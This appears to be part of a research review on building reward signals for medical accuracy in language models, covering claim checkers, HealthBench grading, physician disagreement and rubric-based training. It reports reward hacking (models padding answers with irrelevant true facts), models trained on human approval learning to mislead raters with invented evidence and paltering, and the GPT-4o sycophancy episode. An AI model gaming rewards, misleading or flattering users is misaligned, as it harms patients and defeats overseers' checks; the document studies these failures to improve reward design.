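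Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters. A language model drafted a checklist for each case, and clinicians corrected it. Before training, one model's answers covered 60.7% of the checklist items. The claim reward, including its coverage term, raised that to only 62.8%, while adding the checklist to the reward raised it to 70.1%. Counting claims did little to make the model include the right ones, although the comparison is imperfect because both versions used small additional rewards or left them out.

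### What happens when models train on claim checks

Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and general factual questions to test which parts of a claim-based reward are necessary. "Detail" rewards the number of supported claims, and "relevance" rewards answers that an LLM judge prefers to the original model's. The win rate is how often a stronger judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

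| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the best results on the claim checks but the lowest win rate, because the model had learned to include true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said that it had few details about his work and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance reward fixed most of this problem but slightly reduced precision.

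These gains may be hard to repeat. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the method, its precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, though they used about a tenth of the original training steps. In a common comparison of five methods, the only clear improvements over the untrained model were one small gain and the short answers from FAITH. They trained the methods less than the original studies did, so the original results could still hold.

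The best-documented medical example is *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a large medical model. Its designers wanted to penalize false claims, but they identified two ways a model could exploit a simple penalty. It could dilute an error by adding true but trivial statements, or it could become so cautious that it said little of use. When they tried a constant penalty, false claims fell, but so did the model's score on HealthBench. They therefore made the penalty depend on how good the rest of the answer was:

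R = R_task + λ × R_fact

R_task is the answer's score on a list of medical criteria, from 0 to 1. R_fact is the negative of the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. The multiplier λ is close to 0 when R_task is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, so false claims don't reduce the reward much until the model has learned to answer well.

With this reward, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The HealthBench score fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. The evaluation used a more careful version of the claim checker used in training, so any errors the two versions share would not show up in these figures.

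The varying penalty can give a lower reward to the answer that scores higher on the medical criteria. Suppose refuted or uncertain claims make up 30% of each of two answers by weight. An answer that scores 0.70 on the criteria keeps almost all of that reward, while the penalty reduces a score of 0.95 to about 0.65. Rates this high were uncommon in training, but the example shows that a penalty can change which answers the model learns from in ways the designer didn't intend.

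The system gives a claim more weight if its meaning is close to that of a sentence in the answer. It also merges claims with similar meanings so that the model can't dilute an error with paraphrases. But the weights don't measure how harmful an error is, so a wrong dose for a child may count no more than a wrong date.

Xie and colleagues tried to prevent padding by giving credit only to claims that are both supported and relevant to the patient's report or question. With their full reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's precision rose from 93.5% to 96.6%. Training with a single overall score from an LLM judge reached 95.9%. Without the search for evidence, their reward reached only 94.3%, which suggests that the medical sources provided information the checker lacked.

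### How reliable are the claim labels?

A claim-based reward depends on accurate labels, but an automatic checker can be less reliable when it rejects claims than when it accepts them. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, the checker was correct for 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward based on these labels would often penalize true statements because the search hadn't found support for them. Rare but important medical advice could be penalized most, since fewer pages discuss it.

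The labels are also unstable. Running the process twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues used a fixed collection of about 54,000 drug-label entries, textbook passages and guideline passages. If the collection has no evidence on a claim, their checker can still accept it as established medical consensus. This avoids penalizing ordinary facts that the collection lacks, but it makes the reward depend on the medical knowledge built into the checker.

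Speeding up the checks can introduce further errors. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running many checks at once. *Baichuan-M3* saves time by reusing the labels of earlier claims with similar meanings, and eventually did so for about 80% of claims. Its designers acknowledge that this can treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. A small difference in dose can matter a great deal for a drug such as warfarin.

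### What a combined score can hide

Physicians can avoid some of these problems by writing down what an answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, had GPT-4.1 use HealthBench's physician-written criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even within accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and only 11% for false statements.

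A general check for factual errors also missed specific inaccurate or harmful claims. It found no errors in 93.4% of overviews. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had identified such claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them.

The most useful result for reward design concerns advice to see a doctor. Agnoli and colleagues grouped the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do, then combined accuracy and completeness into one clinical score. Surprisingly, the overviews did best on high-risk questions. The researchers then removed the criteria about seeking care or referring someone to it.

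| Risk of a poor answer | Clinical score | Without criteria about seeking care |
|---|---|---|
| High | 52.4% | 35.9% |
| Medium | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Low | 26.7% | 22.5% |

Much of the high score on risky questions came from telling people to get help. That advice can save a life, and the overviews gave it with the right urgency for 94.9% of the emergency questions. But it is also easy to add to any answer, so a model trained on the combined score could gain many points by learning to write "see a doctor" without learning any more medicine. It might tell the patient on warfarin to get help and still recommend ibuprofen in the meantime. Scoring the referral separately from the rest of the answer would reveal this problem.

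Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the pages cited in each overview supported its statements. They estimate that about 57% of the statements they could check were supported, but an overview's share of supported statements had almost no correlation with its clinical score (0.01). An overview can accurately repeat a poor source, or say something true and cite the wrong page. It can also support every statement but leave out what the patient most needs to know, and such omissions accounted for most of the lost points.

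### When an accurate model doesn't help its users

Even a model that answers accurately may not help people make accurate decisions. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, describes a study of 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios and had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

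When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the problem was that participants often left out details the models needed. They also didn't always act on a model's correct suggestions. A reward based on complete case descriptions can't teach a model to deal with either. If the patient on warfarin asks only, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?", an accurate reply has to begin by asking about other medicines and recent injuries.

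*Baichuan-M3* rewards its model for asking about missing information, but trains it on simulated patients. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. The models in their study are now old, and newer ones may get more of the information they need from a conversation. To find out, a designer would have to test them with people and score the decisions those people make.

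## Whose judgement should count, and what if experts disagree?

Nearly every score for a health answer depends on human judgement at some point. If the people judging can't recognize an error, training may reward it. If competent people disagree, the designer has to decide which view the reward should follow.

### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Raters who can't easily check a fact tend to rely on how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a separate group to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would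 therefore penalize refusals more than factual errors.

The crowdworkers' general impression of a text also affected their fact-checking. As an attention test, the researchers included some texts that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these texts, even though being irrelevant to the prompt does not make a text less true.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write confidently or hesitantly, and in complex or simple language. They estimated the true error rates by checking 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the wording was confident. They also thought hesitant texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones. The hesitant texts actually had fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

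Ratings of quality correlated with ratings of confidence (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Because of the correlation with complexity, a reward model trained on these ratings could favor the dense reply about blood pressure over an equally accurate plain one. The preference for complexity had some basis, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts. However, they were not specialists in the subjects they checked, so their error counts are only estimates.

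### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from reward models trained on human choices. The second was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people who check code usually write only two or three simple ones.

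People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong one.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
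| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct. The story model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained model often contradicted itself. The programs had become harder to read, and incorrect ones now passed the tests that people wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

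*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on part of this result. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the stories. When they gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the cuts restored, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts may not explain the whole original result. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

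The correction makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary training but more relevant to medicine. A reward model without the story in its input can only reward an argument for sounding plausible. A layperson rating a reply about warfarin and ibuprofen is in much the same position, because the facts that would expose the error aren't on the screen. A developer can fix the reward model by adding the story to its input, but teaching a rater pharmacology takes much longer.

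*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval rose while honesty fell, but it counted four kinds of misleading language, whereas *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* concerned wrong answers. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, and all four kinds became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks. One of them was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The reply that told a patient on warfarin how much ibuprofen adults can usually take was misleading in this way, since every sentence in it was true.

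### User approval as a reward

A larger example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

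This reward was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A patient who reads that a blood pressure of 150/95 is "fine" can press thumbs-up within seconds, years before any stroke would occur.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers also reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it followed the users' judgement. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good. In effect, OpenAI had used approval both as a proxy reward and as evidence that the training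 had worked, so its check on the training missed the same problem as the reward.

OpenAI's account can't show how much of the change came from the buttons, because it isn't a controlled experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding user feedback has taught deployed models to please people, but they distinguish user feedback from that of paid raters, who follow instructions and have no personal stake in the answer.

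### How physicians built and tested HealthBench

Physicians can check medical claims that users and crowdworkers can't. OpenAI recruited 262 of them to create HealthBench, released in 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria for grading the replies, almost ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For the patient on warfarin, a physician might give 10 points for advising a same-day medical assessment and subtract 8 for recommending ibuprofen.

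Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for one specific conversation each. Another 34, the "consensus criteria", cover situations that come up repeatedly, such as emergencies or questions that leave out important details. HealthBench used one of these criteria for a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it applied.

A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To test this grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for the consensus criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply graded on one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians.

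The grader can therefore stand in for a physician about as well as another physician could. The test can't show that the grader or the physicians are right, because its only standard of correctness is the physicians' verdicts.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalyzed these verdicts to find out what causes disagreement. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases and were unanimous in the other 77.5%, but chance alone could produce much of this agreement. About 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two graders who chose "met" at random that often would agree about 65% of the time.

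The researchers coded each verdict as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then divided the variance of these numbers into three parts:

- **Physician, 2.4%.** Some physicians are more lenient than others.
- **Criterion, 15.8%.** Replies meet some criteria more often than others.
- **Neither, 81.8%.** This is everything else, including how a particular reply fits a particular criterion.

The disagreement can't be due to a few bad graders. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

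The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, such as whether a reply mentions the head injury, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. As a rough calculation, if two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement then makes up about 60% of the total, and roughly a quarter of the 81.8% consists of differences that physicians agree on.

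The researchers also found that the choice of criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Rewriting the criteria might therefore reduce disagreement less than a designer would hope, at least for criteria that physicians have already vetted.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had labeled some conversations as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as involving a question that medicine can't settle.

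| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagree (the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't) are 0.15 for conversations with no uncertainty and 0.39 for those with missing context or unclear wording, or 2.55 times as high. For conversations with genuine medical ambiguity, the odds are 1.01 times those for conversations with no uncertainty, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.25, so the study detected no effect but can't exclude a small one.

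Physicians may disagree about a reply when the question lacks context. If a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?", one physician may picture a healthy 25-year-old and accept a simple yes, while another may picture an older patient on several medicines and want the model to ask about them first. When the medical guidance itself is unsettled, as with a blood pressure of 135/85, both may know that guidelines differ and want the model to say so.

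The study leaves most of the variation in disagreement unexplained, since missing context accounts for only about 3% of it. The link between missing context and disagreement may also not be entirely causal. Criteria about asking for more information split physicians most often, in 30.0% of cases, and graders may have applied these criteria mainly to conversations that lacked context. Only two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, so when they disagreed there was no majority.

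No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't distinguish lasting differences of opinion from momentary inconsistency. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under simple assumptions, a designer can estimate from the 77.5% how accurate each grader is. Suppose every case has a right answer, each grader finds it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

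p² + (1 − p)² = 0.775

This gives p ≈ 0.87. A majority of three graders is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.95

On these assumptions, two more physicians per case would reduce errors from 13% to 5%. But the equation for p has a second solution, 0.13, because graders who were right only 13% of the time would agree just as often. The calculation therefore has to assume that the graders know their subject.

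It also assumes that all cases are equally hard. If graders were always right on one half of the cases, they would have to be right 66% of the time on the other half to produce the same 77.5% agreement. A majority of three would then be right in 86% of all cases.

Shared errors cause more lasting damage. Suppose every physician learned the same outdated advice about aspirin, and advice of this kind affects 10% of cases. They would all agree on the wrong answer in those cases. If their other errors are independent, the same 77.5% agreement implies the accuracies in the right-hand column.

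| Graders per case | Independent errors | Shared error in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

Both columns fit the observed agreement equally well, so the designer can't tell from the verdicts which one applies. Only outside evidence, such as a current guideline or patient outcomes, can reveal a shared error.

When a dispute concerns values, p has no meaning, because there is no right answer. Physicians might agree on every fact about a drug and still differ on whether a reply should warn about a rare side effect that could scare patients into stopping it. If 60% of them want the warning, a majority of three graders will favor it 65% of the time. With very many graders, the majority will nearly always favor it, but this only shows which opinion is more common.

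### Ways of responding to disagreement

Adding raters is the simplest response to disagreement, and it works best against random mistakes. Having several raters judge every answer in training costs too much, but the verdicts of three physicians would make a better reference score than the verdict of one.

If graders disagree because the case is vague, the simpler fix is for the designer to add details such as the patient's age, medicines and recent injuries before anyone grades the replies. But if the test is whether the model asks for missing details, they have to stay out of the conversation, and the designer can instruct graders to give credit for asking.

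In adjudication, graders discuss their differences and then vote again. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used it in *TASTE*, in a field where experts often disagree. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. After it, researchers' strong preferences matched 68% of the time.

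Some of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can easily correct, and others were about whether a technique would work. The rise from 53% to 68% also includes the effect of dropping preferences that researchers were unsure of, so discussion alone may have achieved less. Someone designing a reward function for medical accuracy who dropped uncertain verdicts would get cleaner training data, but fewer of the borderline cases in which patients most need careful answers.

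HealthBench provides no clear evidence that sending each question to the right specialist improves grading. Physicians disagreed about as often within their apparent specialty as outside it. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. Specialists could also be more accurate without agreeing more often.

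Routing makes most sense when the designer separates the questions first. A physician who knows anticoagulants can judge whether a reply to the patient on warfarin is safe, and a patient can show whether it is clear. If the designer asks a cardiologist to rate the reply's overall quality, the rating will mix expert knowledge of the drug with a guess about whether the patient will understand the reply.

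The designer can also keep the spread of opinion in the reward instead of reducing it to one verdict. Suppose ten physicians judge whether two replies are safe, and all ten accept the first but only six accept the second. With majority voting, both replies earn a reward of 1, so training does not favour the first. If the reward is the share of physicians who accept a reply, the first earns 1.0 and the second 0.6. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend preserving the full set of verdicts to distinguish replies that are wrong from replies that agree with a minority of physicians.

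Averaging physicians' verdicts hides why they object. If four of ten physicians reject a reply, the reward is 0.6 whether they object because it could cause a bleed or because it's wordy. Recording how serious each objection is would fix this. A reward for broad acceptance might also favor bland replies that nobody minds, such as "ask your doctor".

A developer may not need a single answer to disputes about values. In its first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A model could likewise ask patients how much they want to know about rare side effects. But whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is a factual question, so the model's answer shouldn't depend on what the patient prefers.

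### AI judges in place of experts

An LLM judge can grade every answer in a training run, which no panel of physicians can do. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But if the judge and the policy learned from similar text, they may make the same mistakes. A panel of several such judges then has the problem described in the right-hand column of the table above.

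TASTE tested AI judges on a less specific task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which the researchers' preferences were strong and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human researcher would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

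Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so their ranking means little. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals written for different prompts, matching the experts on 69%, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans. But the weak results across several leading models suggest that general ability doesn't automatically bring this kind of agreement with experts.

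Low agreement with experts doesn't prove that the models judge research badly, since the experts may be wrong. Where real outcomes exist, a designer should check both the experts and the AI judge against them. Outcomes for health answers are usually unavailable during training.

AI judges can also be unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026, found that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. A simple test is to reword the judge's instructions and have it grade the same answers again.

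The contrast between HealthBench and TASTE probably has a lot to do with the judge's task. In HealthBench, physicians had already chosen what mattered in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 only had to check whether a reply contained it. In TASTE, the model has to decide for itself what makes one proposal better than another. The subjects differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favors having experts decide what a good answer requires and having a model check individual answers.

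## How does a rubric turn expert judgement into a reward?

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. Experts can use it to record once what a good answer to a prompt needs, and an LLM judge then uses it to check every answer the model produces during training.

### From criteria to a reward

Training a model with rubrics takes five steps.

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for a prompt.
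2. The writer weights each criterion by its importance, using negative weights for things an answer should avoid.
3. The policy writes several answers, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
4. A program combines the marks into one number.
5. An algorithm such as GRPO makes the answers with higher numbers more likely.

The criteria must include any medical knowledge that the judge lacks. A judge can grade an answer on "Recommends the right scan" only if it can identify the right scan. Gunjal and colleagues therefore asked for self-contained criteria, such as one that requires the answer to name a CT scan without contrast as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. The judge then only has to check whether the answer contains that statement.

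Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, combine the marks with the same formula:

R = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and m is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones.

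### A worked example

Suppose a 58-year-old writes, "For half an hour I've had a tight feeling in my chest that spreads to my left arm. Should I see my doctor tomorrow?"

A technical answer reads, "Radiating chest tightness may represent myocardial infarction. Call an ambulance immediately. Chew 300 mg of aspirin unless contraindicated."

A plain answer reads, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself. While you wait, chew an aspirin, unless you're allergic or a doctor has told you not to take it. If the pain stops, you can cancel the ambulance and see your doctor tomorrow."

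The last sentence of the plain answer is dangerous, because the pain of a heart attack can come and go.

| Criterion | Weight | Technical answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Avoids or explains medical terms | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Advises chewing aspirin, with exceptions | +2 | 2 | 2 |
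| Tells the patient not to drive | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says it is safe to wait if the pain stops | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **12** |
| **Reward (total / 20)** | | **0.70** | **0.60** |

The technical answer scores higher, but if the designer changes the penalty from −8 to −5, the plain answer gets 15/20, or 0.75, and overtakes it. A penalty of −5 may still look severe, since it outweighs every positive criterion except the ambulance criterion. In a GRPO group containing only these two answers, the change moves the dangerous plain answer's advantage from −1 to +1.

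The formula can also produce negative rewards. A reply that says only "It's fine to wait if the pain stops" gets 4 points for plain wording and loses 8, for a reward of −0.20. Raising negative rewards to zero would keep all rewards between 0 and 1, but the answers that had negative rewards would then all get the same reward in training, even if some were worse than others.

Another option is to turn the penalty into a positive criterion, "Does not say it is safe to wait", with a weight of +8. The three rewards become 22/28, 20/28 and 4/28, or 0.79, 0.71 and 0.14. The change adds 8 points to every total and divides by 28 instead of 20, so the GRPO advantages stay the same.

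All of these numbers depend on the judge's marks. Rezaei and colleagues compared several LLM judges with human graders on 500 general prompts and 500 science and mathematics prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.81 on the general prompts and 0.77 on the others. LLM judges may also give credit for content that an answer doesn't contain, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit".

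### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested this approach in medicine and science. They gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. The 20,166 medical questions ended up with 7.5 criteria each on average, close to the minimum. The model labeled each criterion, and the researchers gave each label a fixed weight:

- **Essential** (1.0) covers facts and safety checks that an answer can't do without.
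- **Important** (0.7) covers key reasoning and completeness.
- **Optional** (0.3) covers helpful style or extra depth.
- **Pitfall** (0.9) covers common mistakes to avoid.

The researchers compared two ways of using the criteria. In one, the judge marked each criterion and a formula with fixed weights combined the marks. In the other, the judge read all the criteria and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle. But with a single mark, the designer can't see whether an answer lost eight points or five for the dangerous sentence about chest pain.

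The main baseline was a judge that gave such a mark without a rubric or reference answer. Rubrics raised scores over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The gain over a judge with a reference answer was small in this experiment. GPQA-Diamond is the more independent test because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers.

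Rubrics also made a weak judge more useful. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained model scored 26.7% on HealthBench with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With the larger Qwen-14B, it scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without, so the benefit doesn't depend on the judge's size in any simple way.

In further tests, keeping only the rubrics' essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, which Gunjal and colleagues suggest is because models are poor at predicting which mistakes other models will make.

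The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. The formula gives pitfalls a positive weight because they are supposed to be worded like "avoids misinformation". But a pitfall in one of the published examples begins "Does not mention the risks", and a positive weight would reward an answer for leaving them out.

### Checklists for everyday instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to ordinary requests, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. For each of 130,000 requests, a model read several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. It then turned these into yes-or-no questions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

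A judge then scored each answer on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and a program averaged the scores. For questions that code can check, such as whether a text contains three commas, the program also included the code's result in the average. The researchers used the weighted totals to pick the better of two answers, then trained the policy directly on these preferences.

The most informative comparison used the same judge with and without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench both test whether a model follows detailed instructions.

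| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1% | 71.4% |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1% | 75.3% |

The judge was good enough to improve the model only when it had specific questions to answer.

The comparison with reward models is more mixed than the title suggests. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, but one reward model, Skywork, did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Skywork also predicted human preferences more accurately. On pairs of answers that tested safety, it picked the preferred answer 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checklists. The researchers say that checklists can't replace safety training. The method also takes a lot of computing, since grading took about four days on eight high-end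 graphics processors.

### Who writes the criteria

Having experts write the criteria is the most direct way to get their judgement into a reward, but it takes a great deal of their time, as it did for HealthBench's physicians. Gunjal and colleagues tested sources of criteria that need less expert time by training the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluating it on 1,000 others.

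| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |

A model given a reference answer did about as well as the physicians, and a model without one did worse. This suggests that experts can contribute by writing or approving good answers, which a model then breaks down into criteria. It doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because the reference answers already contained expert knowledge.

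Rezaei and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics. Training with them gave better results than training with model-written rubrics on seven of nine measures. However, the model that wrote the rubrics apparently had no reference answers to work from, and some of the measures used human-written rubrics for grading, which may have favored the models trained on them.

Training a model with rubrics written from memory can make its health answers worse. Shao and colleagues trained a model to research questions on the web and write long answers with citations. In a short training run, rubrics that a model wrote from memory lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8. When the rubric writer could search the web first, the score rose slightly, from 37.5 to 37.9.

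A rubric's mistakes also depend on where its criteria come from. A model that writes criteria from an incomplete reference answer will probably leave out the points missing from that answer.

### Consensus rubrics

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce such mistakes by requiring several models to agree. For each of 5,166 prompts, mostly medical, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed errors and grouped criteria that made the same point. A point stayed in the rubric only if all three models had proposed it. Each rubric had up to ten of these criteria, plus two general ones for factual correctness and appropriateness.

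Two medical experts then compared consensus rubrics with rubrics from single models for 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Both experts rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the single-model criteria. But they judged nearly all the criteria in both groups to be medically valid, so the consensus mainly removed irrelevant criteria, not false ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may share an error, and that a useful point is lost if only one or two of them include it.

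All the criteria have equal weight. The judge gives each one +1 if the content is correct, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong, and the reward is the average mark. With only 1 and 0, an answer that gives the wrong dose would get the same mark as one that gives no dose.

This scoring can still produce ties. In the chest-pain example, the technical answer meets three of the five positive criteria and misses the other two, so its reward is 3/5. The plain answer meets four, but a judge could mark its ambulance advice as wrong because the answer's last sentence undermines it. Its reward would then be (4 − 1)/5, which is also 3/5.

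When all eight answers in a group get the same score, GRPO provides no training signal, so Zhu and colleagues split the answers into four pairs and have a judge compare each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. In these comparisons, the judge can also consider a clear danger that the rubric doesn't cover.

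The researchers added these components one at a time to a small model, Qwen3-4B. HealthBench-Hard consists of difficult HealthBench conversations, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from a single model | 23.6 to 26.0 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| Consensus rubrics and three marks | 36.4 | 44.4 |
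| Consensus rubrics, three marks and tie-breaking | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The HealthBench-Hard gains are large, but most of them don't carry over to other medical tests. On five multiple-choice medical benchmarks, the final model gained only 0.4 points on average, and its PubMedQA score fell from 76.4 to 71.8. Training may have made the model's answers fuller more than it improved its medical knowledge. Fuller answers can still help patients, but multiple-choice tests can't measure that improvement.

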